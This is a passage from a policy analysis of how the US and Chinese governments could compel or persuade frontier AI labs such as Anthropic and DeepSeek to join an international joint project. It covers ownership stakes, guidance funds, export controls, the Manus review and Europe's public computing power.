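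Other parts of the government got considerable help from Anthropic by cooperating with it. In the spring of 2026, while the lawsuits were running, Anthropic briefed several agencies on a new Mythos model before releasing it outside the company. It later gave government partners access and helped to secure critical software at no cost to its national security customers. Lin cited reports that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy the model in April. She saw this as evidence that officials did not really believe Anthropic was a saboteur. The company's cooperation also shows that it was willing to contribute on terms it accepted, even though it had refused an ultimatum.

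### Whether forbidding is easier than compelling

These cases seem to show that Washington can forbid more easily than it can compel. Lutnick's letter took effect within hours, but almost nine months after Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic still had not consented to two uses of a model the Pentagon already had.

The comparison is imperfect because the government used different tools. In February it threatened to compel Anthropic but punished the company instead, and in June it gave Anthropic a binding order. The Pentagon never tested whether the Defense Production Act could force a lab to supply a model on the government's terms. Officials may have doubted that such an order would survive in court, or decided that switching to OpenAI and Google was less trouble. The February dispute is good evidence that punishment failed to change Anthropic's mind, but only weak evidence of what compulsion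 would have done.

Prohibitions do not always succeed either. Hegseth's ban on all dealings between Anthropic and military contractors failed in court because no law authorised it. The government withdrew the Fable 5 order before it faced a comparable test. Both cases also involve Anthropic, which was founded on a concern for safety and whose founders and trust are free to disappoint investors, so another lab might have given in.

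There are still reasons to expect that Washington will find it easier to stop a lab from selling a model than to make the lab join a pool. A company can obey a ban by doing nothing, and officials can see at once whether a model is offline. Contributing a lab takes years of willing work from people who can resign or quietly do less than their best. An 18-day ban cost the Treasury almost nothing, whereas the Constitution would require the government to pay for a lab it took. An American negotiator could therefore promise with some confidence that a lab would stop selling a model to foreigners, but a promise to deliver Anthropic itself would depend on people who had refused to give up two clauses.

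### Pressure without compulsion

Washington might not need to compel the labs if it could reward cooperation and penalize refusal. They already want its business. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports close ties between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, based on military records that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. Hegseth was right when he told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the break with Anthropic.

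This kind of competition would help most if a treaty promised "a leading American lab" without naming one, because Washington could then turn to another lab if the first refused. It would help less with a project like OpenSeek, which would start out behind if only the second-strongest lab agreed to join.

Legal pressure has also become more threatening. Anthropic estimated that the measures against it would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if they took full effect, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns. It held out, but after the first month Lin's order protected it from the worst effects. The next lab to refuse might have less protection. The trade group CCIA, which supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (CCIA, 2026) that the September ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain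 risk. Anthropic argues that companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If the full court lets the ruling stand, a threat like Hegseth's will be more credible.

Chip policy shows how a government can use its power to forbid something to get what it wants. In August 2025 the chip makers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give Washington 15 per cent of their revenue from certain sales to China in return for export licences. The government had no direct claim to that money, but the companies needed its permission to export. It has less of this power over the labs, which can buy chips for data centres in the United States without an export licence, though it has more when they want to build abroad. Belfield's plan would extend the pressure to labs at home by having chip makers serve the joint project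 first.

This is a serious argument, and Altman's suggestion that labs give shares to the public supports it, since nobody had forced him to make it. But in all these examples the company stays in business. A lab that accepts the Pentagon's terms still gets paid, and a chip maker that gives up 15 per cent of its revenue keeps the rest. A joint project that absorbed a lab would end it as an independent business, so its shareholders would gain little from a promise of future federal contracts.

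## State money in Chinese AI developers

China's national and local governments have been buying stakes in technology companies for more than twenty years, whereas the US government only began to discuss owning part of American AI labs in 2026. But Chinese state investors hold only about 5 per cent of DeepSeek, the lab in Goldstein and Salib's example of a merger, and almost none of its votes. Its shares would not let Beijing hand over the lab just by signing an agreement.

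Much of the state's money reaches companies through government guidance funds, which use public money to draw other capital into industries the state favours.

### How a guidance fund works

Suppose that a city wants an AI industry and has 300 million yuan to spend on one.

1. The city puts the 300 million into a new fund, which is a limited partnership.
2. Outside partners add 700 million. Chinese officials call this "social capital", but it often comes from state-owned companies and state banks, as Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*.
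3. A general partner manages the fund and chooses its investments. The other partners supply money and share the profits.
4. The fund pays 100 million for 5 per cent of an AI company. In return, the company may have to open an office or a factory in the city.
5. Some years later the fund sells its stake, ideally after the company has listed on a stock exchange.

The city supplied 30 per cent of the fund, which holds 5 per cent of the company, so the city's indirect share of the company is 1.5 per cent. The fund's general partner votes the whole 5 per cent.

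State money usually passes through more than one fund before it reaches a company. Beraja and colleagues found that government funds put 73 per cent of the money they invested into other funds first. Wang, in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, describes a national fund that puts money into regional funds, which pass it to smaller funds typically run by private venture capitalists.

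It is not always clear who makes the investment decisions. According to Beraja and colleagues, a government agency typically acts as general partner and can veto investments. Under Fujian province's rules (福建省财政厅, *福建省省级政府投资基金管理办法*, 2025), departments should generally stay out of investment decisions and not pick projects. But Wang notes that state investors often interfere even when someone else manages the fund, and that some insist on approving every decision or choose the companies themselves.

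The local condition in step 4 is a reinvestment requirement, called *fantou* in Chinese. Wang links it to the careers of local officials, who change posts every three to five years and want results before they leave. A lab that had promised a city jobs or a data centre might have to break that promise to join an international project, and the city would have reason to object.

Exit terms could cause more trouble. According to Wang, more than 80 per cent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals include a redemption clause, which obliges the company to buy back the investor's stake, with interest, if it misses a target such as a listing date. In about two thirds of cases the founder is personally liable too. If a lab dropped a planned listing to join a joint project, its investors might be able to demand their money back at once.

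The central government has tried to correct some of the problems with government investment funds. The General Office of the State Council's *Guiding Opinions on Promoting the High-Quality Development of Government Investment Funds* (2025) addressed local governments that used funds to poach companies from their neighbours, and officials who micromanaged investments. Later rules banned funds from disguising loans as share purchases, and in June 2026 the State Council told counties that in principle they should not set up new funds, according to 张 and 张 in *政策组合拳落地，政府投资基金迈入高质量发展新阶段*.

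### Targets and money raised

The largest figures for guidance funds are usually targets. At the end of 2024, China had 2,023 industrial and venture guidance funds with a combined target of 10.39 trillion yuan. Investors had committed 6.44 trillion, or 62 per cent, though they had not necessarily paid all of it in. Wang, who gives these figures, found no reliable ones for 2025.

The national venture capital guidance fund began operating in December 2025 as a fund of "up to" 1 trillion yuan, but only 100 billion of that was central government money, according to *China Launches CNY1 Trillion Venture Capital Guidance Fund to Back Hard Technology* (Zhu, 2025). Local governments, state companies, banks and private investors were supposed to supply the rest.

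The national AI industry investment fund is smaller and more specialised. The industry and finance ministries set it up in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan, about $8.2 billion, to invest in young companies across the AI supply chain. Part of the money came from the state's much larger semiconductor fund. The entire fund would buy less than a tenth of DeepSeek at its October 2026 valuation.

These sums understate how much state money matters to Chinese start-ups, because other investors have withdrawn. Foreign investors took part in deals worth 54.8 per cent of Chinese venture investment in 2018, but only about 20 per cent in 2023. In 2024, state-owned capital made up 82 per cent of new contributions from limited partners, the investors who provide a fund's money. An ordinary Chinese start-up would therefore find it hard to avoid state money altogether, even if it dealt only with private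 funds.

### Research on government venture capital

Beraja and colleagues combined two investment databases with China's company register to trace the holdings of 1,863 government funds. They followed these through up to four layers of ownership, until they had traced more than 90 per cent of the money to companies that make or sell something. Between 2000 and 2023 the funds invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI companies. This was 23 per cent of their investment, close to the 21 per cent that private venture funds put into AI.

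At the time of investment, though, the companies that private funds picked had produced three times as much software as those that government funds picked. The government-backed companies then grew faster, by around 500 per cent by the end of 2023, but the privately backed companies still produced more in total. High percentage growth is easier from a low base. For example, a company that goes from one program to six has grown by 500 per cent, while one that goes from three to twelve has grown by only 300 per cent but has twice as many programs.

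Of the companies that received both government and private money, about 71 per cent got the government money first. Private investors were more likely to follow when a government fund invested directly than when it invested through another fund. Beraja and colleagues conclude that private investors treat a government fund's choice of company as information, perhaps about which companies suit future policy. They cannot rule out that investors were also buying political connections.

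In an experiment, Colonnelli, Li and Liu (2024) asked Chinese fund managers to rate randomly varied profiles of possible investors. The managers on average disliked investors with government ties, mainly because they feared political interference, and the best-performing firms disliked them most. Strong companies may therefore take state money later than weak ones, or insist on better terms.

These studies provide little evidence about who owns the frontier labs. Beraja and colleagues identified 1.4 million "AI firms" by searching registered business descriptions for terms such as "big data", "robotics" and "automation". Few of those firms could train a leading model. The research explains how the state supports the industry, but finding out what the state owns in the leading labs requires examining each one individually.

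### DeepSeek's two rounds

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 and funded it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer. DeepSeek first took outside money in June 2026, when it raised about 50 billion yuan. Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang himself was the largest investor, with around 20 billion yuan, despite speculation that the state's semiconductor fund would lead the round. The internet company Tencent invested about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion.

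Almost all the outside investors had to pay into a partnership that Liang managed. They gave up their votes and promised not to sell for five years unless DeepSeek listed sooner, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which summarises a report by The Information. The exception was the national AI fund, which invested about 1 billion yuan directly and kept its voting rights.

DeepSeek's second round closed in October at 105.5 billion yuan, about $15.8 billion. The company had doubled its target, partly because chips were becoming more expensive. In China the price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan during the four months of fundraising. State investors supplied about 27 per cent of the money, compared with 2 per cent in June. They included the telephone companies China Mobile and China Telecom, the insurer China Life and the investment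 bank CITIC Securities.

The 27 per cent is a share of the new money, not of DeepSeek. An investor's stake is what it paid divided by the company's value after the round. Jiang gives the June valuation as 400 billion yuan, so the national fund's 1 billion bought 0.25 per cent. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) gives the October valuation as 615.5 billion, at which another 1 billion bought 0.16 per cent.

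| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | About 50 billion yuan | 105.5 billion yuan |
| Value of DeepSeek after the round | 400 billion yuan | 615.5 billion yuan |
| State investors' share of the new money | 2% | 27% |
| State investors' money | About 1 billion yuan | About 28.5 billion yuan |
| Share of DeepSeek it bought | 0.25% | About 4.6% |
| Share bought by the national AI fund's 1 billion | 0.25% | 0.16% |

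The June valuation is uncertain. *DeepSeek Considers Doubling Funding Round to $15 Billion* (China Money Network, 2026) gives about 350 billion yuan, based on an investor's filing, and *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘, 2026) gives about 330 billion. Even at the lower figure, the fund would have bought only a 0.3 per cent stake.

Company records support the October estimate. The new investors' partnership owns 17.3 per cent of DeepSeek, and *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) lists each of the 31 investors' shares in it. State-linked investors, including a fund connected to the chip maker SMIC, hold about 26.5 per cent of the partnership, or 4.6 per cent of DeepSeek. An investor outside the partnership received new shares equal to another 0.16 per cent of DeepSeek. One billion yuan would buy exactly that stake, so the national AI fund probably bought its shares directly again.

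If that is right, the national fund now owns about 0.4 per cent of DeepSeek, after dilution of its June stake, and all the state investors together own about 5 per cent. The total may be slightly higher, because some state money is held through private funds. 杨 reports that the backers of one fund run by Monolith, a private venture firm, include Zijin Mining. Zijin's largest shareholder is an investment company owned by a county government in Fujian, which therefore has a very small, indirect interest in the lab.

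### Who controls DeepSeek

State investors have an even smaller share of the votes than of the profits. Those in the October partnership have no votes either, according to 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*. Liang owns 99 per cent of the partnership's general partner, a company that contributed 0.0001 per cent of the partnership's capital. China Mobile and CITIC Securities each have a claim on about 1.3 per cent of DeepSeek, but Liang decides how to vote the shares.

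He would have a majority without them. IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) estimates his direct and indirect holdings at 67.42 per cent. Chinese company law requires two thirds of the votes for a merger or a change to a company's articles, so Liang probably has just enough to approve a merger alone and far more than enough to block one. Zuckerberg has similar power at Meta, but Liang also has a claim on most of the profits.

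The state investors seem to have accepted Liang's terms. Investors who asked for changes were generally told there was no room for negotiation, and DeepSeek rejected some candidates, according to 杨. One state investor stayed out because its rules did not allow it to invest through such a structure. Demand for shares exceeded supply, so Liang could do without that investor.

Beijing could try to buy the company. At the October valuation, the 95 per cent that state investors do not own would cost about 585 billion yuan, or $87 billion. That is nearly ten times the national AI fund, but about a thirtieth of the $2.7 trillion that OpenAI and Anthropic would cost together. Money would be a much smaller obstacle for Beijing than for Washington, although a voluntary sale would need Liang's agreement.

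The price may soon be harder to settle. DeepSeek has reportedly hired CITIC Securities to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, planned for 2027. CITIC Securities is also one of the state-linked investors, so it would earn fees from the listing as well as any gain on its stake. After the listing, a transfer to a joint project would also affect ordinary Chinese savers, much as a transfer of Anthropic would now affect American ones.

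### The other leading developers

Zhipu fits the guidance-fund pattern better than DeepSeek does. It grew out of Tsinghua University in 2019, and investors tied to the governments of Beijing, Hangzhou, Zhuhai, Chengdu and Shanghai bought stakes before it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. A group around the founders was still the largest shareholder when it listed. Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by the Saudi state oil company Aramco, had also invested in 2024. If China's central government promised Zhipu to a joint project, it would have to deal with the founders, the public shareholders and several city governments that had invested for local reasons.

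MiniMax listed in Hong Kong a day after Zhipu, but its main backers were private. Alibaba was its largest outside shareholder, and Tencent and the games company miHoYo also held stakes. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, has shares with extra votes. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority bought shares in the listing, so Abu Dhabi's state funds have money in both American and Chinese labs and might benefit from a merger of the two sides.

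A Hong Kong listing lets foreign funds buy shares easily, and the exchange's rules require a shareholder vote before a company disposes of most of its business. The listing also gives the company a public price, which can change quickly. In June, Zhipu was worth $95 billion and MiniMax $17.7 billion, according to Jiang. Both later fell sharply, partly because early investors became free to sell, as 智东西 reported in October. If two governments agreed to exchange labs of equal value, those values might differ widely a few months later.

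Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, had not gone public by October but was considering a listing in early 2027 after reaching a $50 billion valuation, according to China Money Network. Alibaba bought about 36 per cent of Moonshot in 2024, and later rounds have reduced that share. Alibaba thus has a financial interest in two of its competitors, as Google does in Anthropic.

Alibaba develops its Qwen models inside a much larger business, as Alphabet does with Google DeepMind. Its shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, and it has no controlling shareholder. A partnership of senior managers can nominate most of the directors. Foreign shareholders own part of a Cayman Islands company that controls some of the Chinese businesses only through contracts. Transferring Qwen could leave them with shares in a company that no longer controlled the models, and they would probably want compensation.

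ByteDance, the private company behind TikTok and the Doubao chatbot, has even larger foreign holdings. It said in 2023 that global institutional investors owned about 60 per cent, while its employees and its founder, Zhang Yiming, had about 20 per cent each. The investors included the American firms General Atlantic and Susquehanna. Zhang reportedly holds more than half of the votes. The state's one well-known holding is a golden share of 1 per cent in a Chinese subsidiary.

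The companies' ages help explain these differences. Alibaba and ByteDance raised much of their money when foreign funds still dominated Chinese venture capital. Zhipu sought large sums after local governments had replaced many of those funds. DeepSeek avoided both kinds of investor for three years because Liang could fund it himself.

### What "state-linked" means

Zhipu is the developer whose ownership best fits the term "state-linked", because several city governments helped build it up as shareholders. Even in Zhipu's case, the term doesn't mean that the state holds a majority or that the cities vote together. A Hangzhou fund and a Shanghai fund may each want Zhipu's next office in their own city, and neither necessarily shares the central government's goals.

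DeepSeek became financially linked to the Chinese state in 2026, when state companies provided more than a quarter of the money in its largest funding round. Two of them, China Mobile and China Telecom, also run data centres that could be useful to DeepSeek. The state companies may have influence beyond their shareholdings, but their shares would not let Beijing vote DeepSeek into a joint project against Liang's wishes.

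Foreign investors own far more of Alibaba and ByteDance than the Chinese state does, so calling either company "state-backed" is misleading if the term refers to shareholding. MiniMax and Moonshot relied mainly on private backers in their early years, though Moonshot's shareholders may have changed considerably as its valuation rose.

On paper, a Chinese negotiator who promised to add DeepSeek to a pool of labs would face much the same problem as an American who promised Meta's AI unit. The company's founder could refuse, and the government would not have enough shareholder votes to overrule him. Whether DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, could refuse in practice depends on the powers that the Communist Party and the Chinese state have over companies they do not own.

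## How Beijing directs labs it does not own

Beijing can stop a Chinese AI company from selling itself abroad even if the state owns none of its shares. In April 2026 it ordered the American company Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders. Beijing also decides whether some of the country's leading AI engineers may travel. These powers keep technology and people in China, but pooling labs would also require a government that could make its labs join.

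### Party committees and golden shares

The Communist Party's constitution requires a party organisation in any workplace with three or more party members, and Chinese company law obliges firms to accommodate it. In state-owned companies, the party committee discusses major decisions before the directors vote. Party organisations in private firms have less power. They promote party policy and encourage the firm to obey the law, but they have no formal right to decide its strategy. They also give officials a regular contact inside the company.

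In April 2018, regulators closed a popular joke app belonging to ByteDance. The company's founder, Zhang Yiming, responded by apologising publicly and promising to strengthen "party-building" at ByteDance and give official media more prominence.

*Party Building or Noisy Signaling?* (Lin and Milhaupt, 2021) examines changes to the charters of listed Chinese companies. The party had told state-owned companies to write its role into their charters, and most did. Only a small minority of private companies did the same, and those with political connections were more likely to. A private firm may therefore add such a clause to show loyalty, so the clause is weak evidence that the party runs the firm. It is not publicly known whether party members at DeepSeek have any say over its models.

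Golden shares give officials a more formal position. In April 2021, a company backed by state funds bought 1 per cent of a ByteDance subsidiary in Beijing and appointed one of its three directors, Wu Shugang, a former official of the internet regulator. An ordinary investor with 1 per cent would not normally get a board seat. Wu could not outvote the other two directors, but he could follow the board's plans and tell it early what officials wanted. State investors have also taken 1 per cent stakes in units of Alibaba and the social media company Weibo.

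These shares mostly concern news, video and other online content. They are in Chinese subsidiaries, so they would not let the state transfer the parent company. There is no public record of officials using one to obtain a model's weights. The national AI fund's small voting stake in DeepSeek is not known to carry special rights.

### Registration, travel and chips

Any company that wants to offer a generative AI service to the Chinese public has to deal with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the CAC's filing and registration system as the main way such services get clearance. Developers of large language models must also carry out security assessments. Baidu offered its chatbot Ernie Bot to a limited group from March 2023 but opened it to everyone only on 31 August, after the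 regulator approved it.

American labs voluntarily let officials test their models, whereas Chinese labs must register the models they use in services for the public in China. A Chinese lab can train a model for its own research without registering it, so officials who rely on the register may not know about the lab's best model.

Officials have more direct power over staff. *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026) cites a May 2026 Bloomberg report that leading AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed permission before going abroad. China already had similar limits for nuclear scientists, some university researchers and executives of state companies. New rules that took effect on 15 September allow exit bans on people who might endanger China's industrial or technological security, according to *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*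 (The New Indian Express, 2026).

Two weeks later, Bloomberg's sources said that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission, even for short trips. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site that summarised the report, added that officials planned to extend the requirement to more people. These accounts rest on anonymous sources, and it is unclear how often officials refuse a request.

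Chips give the government another way to influence labs. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering a chip that Nvidia had designed for China. In November, Reuters reported that officials had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Labs therefore have to adapt their models to Chinese hardware if they want to run them in those centres or sell them to government offices that use the centres.

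DeepSeek's experience suggests that official pressure has limits. According to the Financial Times in August 2025, officials encouraged the lab to train its next model on Huawei's chips. Training kept failing, even with Huawei engineers on site, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training while still trying to use Huawei's to run the finished model. The lab lost months of work trying to do what officials wanted, but Huawei's chips were not good enough for training.

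### The Manus review

Manus makes an AI agent, software that carries out tasks such as market research and coding on its own. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, began in China. In May 2025 the company raised $75 million in a round led by the American venture firm Benchmark, then closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and moved to Singapore, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). The move helped it avoid American limits on investing in Chinese AI companies.

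At the end of December 2025, Meta announced that it was buying Manus for more than $2 billion. Several Chinese ministries began investigating within two weeks. In April 2026, the foreign investment security review office of China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), prohibited the purchase and told the companies to reverse it. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) gives this sequence and quotes a research institute at Fudan University that criticized Manus's move to Singapore, comparing it to taking a bath to wash off its Chinese origins.

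Meta maintained that the deal "complied fully with applicable law", but it obeyed the order to unwind it. By June it had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus, according to Lee's *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (2026). On 11 August Manus announced that it would be independent again. *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) reported that Manus told users it had to comply with regulators "in specific parts of the world" and would delete data they had generated since 29 December. China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) called the split a rare unwinding of a major international technology deal.

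This is the best evidence of Beijing's reach, because Manus had already left China and its buyer was American. Neither company has fully explained why it gave in. Manus's founders are Chinese citizens, and Meta earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers, so both companies had reasons to comply even if they doubted that Chinese law applied to them.

The order came too late to succeed completely, though. Meta had owned Manus for several months by the time it cut the last ties. It could return the company and delete the data, but its engineers would still know what they had learned. Beijing removed the foreign owner but did not try to take Manus over, leaving the company to run itself.

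### The October 2026 draft export controls

China lets companies export most technologies freely, requires a licence for restricted ones and bans the export of others, according to Hogan Lovells' *2024-2025 Global AI Trends Guide*. The government has used these controls against an American demand before. In August 2020, three weeks after Trump issued an executive order against TikTok, the commerce ministry restricted exports of technology for personalised recommendations, according to Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*. ByteDance then needed Beijing's permission to sell TikTok's recommendation algorithm.

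On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the list, 23 of them in AI. They would prohibit the export of 14 of the 40 and restrict the export of the other 26. The commerce ministry's announcement (商务部, 2026) divides the AI technologies into models, agents, computing clusters and information processing.

The prohibited group would include models trained on the country's most sensitive data and agents for defence or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). For other large models, 荣 lists three thresholds, any one of which would make the core technology restricted:

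- training takes at least 10^26 calculations;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters, the numbers it learns during training;
- its capability ranks among the top ten in the world.

The last threshold would cover almost any model a joint project would want. But the controls exclude technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks in the top ten, yet its developer has published the weights, so the new rules would hardly affect it. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 has more than 2 trillion parameters and is closed, so it would not qualify for the exemption.

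A commerce ministry spokesperson explained how the controls would treat different ways of taking a restricted model abroad. Under an automatic licence, the exporter still has to apply but can go ahead almost at once.

| How the technology goes abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Foreigners use the model through a website, app or programming interface | Not an export of the model |
| A company makes new technology open-source | Automatic licence |
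| A company does joint research using foreign resources | Automatic licence |
| A company runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Export, but an automatic licence may apply |
| A company installs the model on a foreign customer's computers | Export that needs a licence |

The public could comment until 15 November. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of any listed technology must register with the ministry before transferring ownership to a foreigner, licensing the technology for use abroad, or letting a foreign entity own or control it. This requirement also covers exports that were already under way. Exporters must name the recipient and country, describe the technology and its intended use, and estimate the price.

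DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 23 October. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026), relying on a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, called this state approval, while 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) called it the completion of a registration procedure. MiniMax's registration covered some recent and forthcoming models, for both open release and licensing abroad. The announcement only requires companies to provide information, but registering a model before its release also gives officials time to object.

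Beijing has reasons not to object too often to open-weight releases. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* argues that open weights help China withstand American chip controls and widen the market for its own chips. In July 2026, officials talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Moonshot still published the full weights of its powerful Kimi K3 that month.

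### What a project hosted abroad would need from Beijing

Suppose that OpenSeek, the proposed merger of OpenAI and DeepSeek, set up its headquarters in Singapore. DeepSeek could easily contribute its published models, but anyone can already download those. The project would need DeepSeek's unpublished models, its training methods and the people who understand them, and Beijing has been trying to keep all of these under control.

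The ministry would have to hear about the plan first. Transferring ownership of DeepSeek's intellectual property to the new company would require registration, and so would licensing it. If the new company took over DeepSeek, a foreign entity might gain control of its technology. The takeover could also lead to the kind of security review that ended Meta's purchase of Manus.

The draft would normally require a licence to put restricted weights on the project's computers in Singapore. DeepSeek could avoid this by keeping the weights in China and letting its American partners use them through an API. But the partners would depend on a connection that DeepSeek or Beijing could cut, whereas Goldstein and Salib's plan requires both sides to have the model itself.

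Some of the rules might help a project that Beijing wanted. Joint research using foreign resources qualifies for an automatic licence, and the spokesperson promised easier exports for certain shared work among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China has promoted. The same officials could therefore quickly approve a project led by China and delay one led by the United States.

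Staff would be harder to move than files. DeepSeek's engineers and some executives' families might need permission to go to Singapore. Staff whose families stayed in China could feel pressure to follow Beijing's instructions even while working for the joint project. Their American colleagues would know this and might hesitate to share secrets with them.

If Beijing had signed the agreement, it could grant all these permissions. The controls mainly stop labs from joining a foreign project on their own. But the project would train new models and hire new people every year, so one permission at the start would not be enough. An American partner would have to trust Beijing to keep granting permission, much as a Chinese partner would have to trust Washington after the Fable 5 order.

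### The case against assuming command

In *High Wire* (2024), the legal scholar Angela Zhang describes a party-state that is less orderly than the single chain of command these powers can suggest. In her account, top leaders set a broad direction and leave the details to agencies. When the leaders signal that they want tougher regulation, the agencies compete to show that they are acting, and companies have few ways to resist. When the damage to the economy becomes obvious, the leaders change course and the agencies become lenient.

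The campaign against technology companies that began in 2020 followed this pattern. Regulators stopped the $37 billion listing of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to begin. Over the next two years, Chinese technology companies lost more than $1 trillion of market value, and officials then began to reassure private business. In a 2025 article in The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke cite that year's law to promote the private sector as a sign of looser state control. They also found no sign of a large state project to build artificial general intelligence.

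A founder with most of the votes, as Liang Wenfeng has at DeepSeek, can refuse a merger under company law, but Ant's history shows that this protection may not last. Its founder, Jack Ma, controlled more than half of the votes when regulators stopped the listing. In January 2023 Ant announced a restructuring that left him with about 6 per cent, without the state buying him out. But the change took more than two years, and Ant remained a private business. A joint AI project could not wait that long for a lab whose models would be out of date within months.

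Cities that have invested in a lab may not want to give it up either, and local officials have resisted central orders before. During the campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, some under-reported emissions and interfered with monitors to protect local factories, and Beijing had to send its own inspection teams.

The ministries in Beijing also have different aims. The CAC oversees online content and data, the industry ministry oversees standards, and the NDRC oversees planning and investment, while the security ministries and the army have their own interests in AI. Asia Society describes the system as "fragmented by design". The foreign and commerce ministries can negotiate with Washington, but they cannot make the security, military and planning bodies carry out a deal. The NDRC can overrule the commerce ministry in sensitive cases. A Chinese negotiator who promised to contribute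 DeepSeek might therefore need the consent of several other government bodies, although an order from Xi would probably settle most of their disagreements.

Companies have also found ways to resist. Technology firms reportedly opposed the National Data Administration's early attempts to list the data they hold, because the data is commercially valuable. Manus closed its Chinese offices before officials intervened. Travel limits may encourage others to leave early too, since ambitious engineers may expect to need permission later. Their departure would make it harder for Chinese labs to catch up with American ones, as the government wants.

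### Stopping, inspecting and handing over

Beijing's power to restrain labs is well documented. It made Meta give up Manus, and it reportedly requires leading engineers to ask before they travel. Washington has similar power, as it showed with Fable 5, but Anthropic took the Pentagon to court and won part of its case. No Chinese lab is known to have challenged an order in court. Beijing's advantage therefore lies more in how hard its orders are to contest than in how much it can forbid.

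Beijing and Washington are more evenly matched on inspection, because Beijing can order one more easily but Washington has more experience of carrying one out. Chinese officials can demand a security assessment before a public launch. In September 2026 the CAC was checking DeepSeek and Moonshot on suspicion of passing users' prompts to Anthropic's Claude, according to a Gizmodo report that InternetUA relayed. But China has no agency with clear responsibility for judging the risks of frontier models. Its AI safety association is a network of institutes and does not test models itself, although some of its members do. The American testing centre has worked more closely with leading labs, even though it depends on their consent.

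Beijing's power to hand over a lab is only presumed. It is not known to have made any frontier lab give its weights, staff and future research to another organisation, at home or abroad. The closest case is the Manus order, which required the companies to undo a completed deal, but that restored Manus's independence. Ma lost control of Ant, yet the company kept its business and its staff.

Liang would probably find it harder to refuse Xi than Anthropic's founders found it to refuse Hegseth. He has no comparable protection in court, and officials can affect his access to chips, his licences and his freedom to travel. A Chinese promise to deliver DeepSeek's signature and files might therefore be more credible than an American promise to deliver Anthropic's. Officials could also send the engineers to Singapore, but could not easily tell whether the engineers were doing their best work there.

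## What Europe would contribute and who could sign for it

The American and Chinese governments would each have to persuade or force a private lab to join a pool, but each can sign a treaty for its whole country. In Europe, the EU, its 27 member states and Britain all control different things that a joint project would want. No European-owned company matches OpenAI or DeepSeek. European governments can most easily offer computing power, but they own less of it than their plans suggest.

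### Public compute

Much of Europe's public compute, meaning AI computing power that public bodies own or pay for, comes through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU). The EU and participating countries use it to buy supercomputers together. The most powerful is JUPITER in Germany, which has about 24,000 AI chips and cost about €500 million. The EU and Germany each paid half. EuroHPC JU owns the machine, a German research centre runs it, and the EU and Germany divide the computing time in proportion to what they paid.

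JUPITER came fifth in the November 2026 TOP500 ranking of supercomputers, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). Few American AI companies submit their clusters to that ranking, so it is a poor guide to how Europe compares with them. A second machine of JUPITER's class, Alice Recoque, will arrive in France in 2027.

Europe also has 19 "AI factories" in 16 countries, which combine supercomputers with technical help for researchers and small companies. EuroHPC JU puts the investment in them at €2.6 billion. Even the best of them will mainly produce "middle-range AI models", according to *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), which created a larger kind of site, the AI gigafactory.

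The EU wants up to seven gigafactories. Four would have at least 75,000 AI chips each and three at least 100,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). Together, the seven would have at least 600,000 chips, 25 times as many as JUPITER has. Most of the chips would still come from American companies (Stan, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*, 2026).

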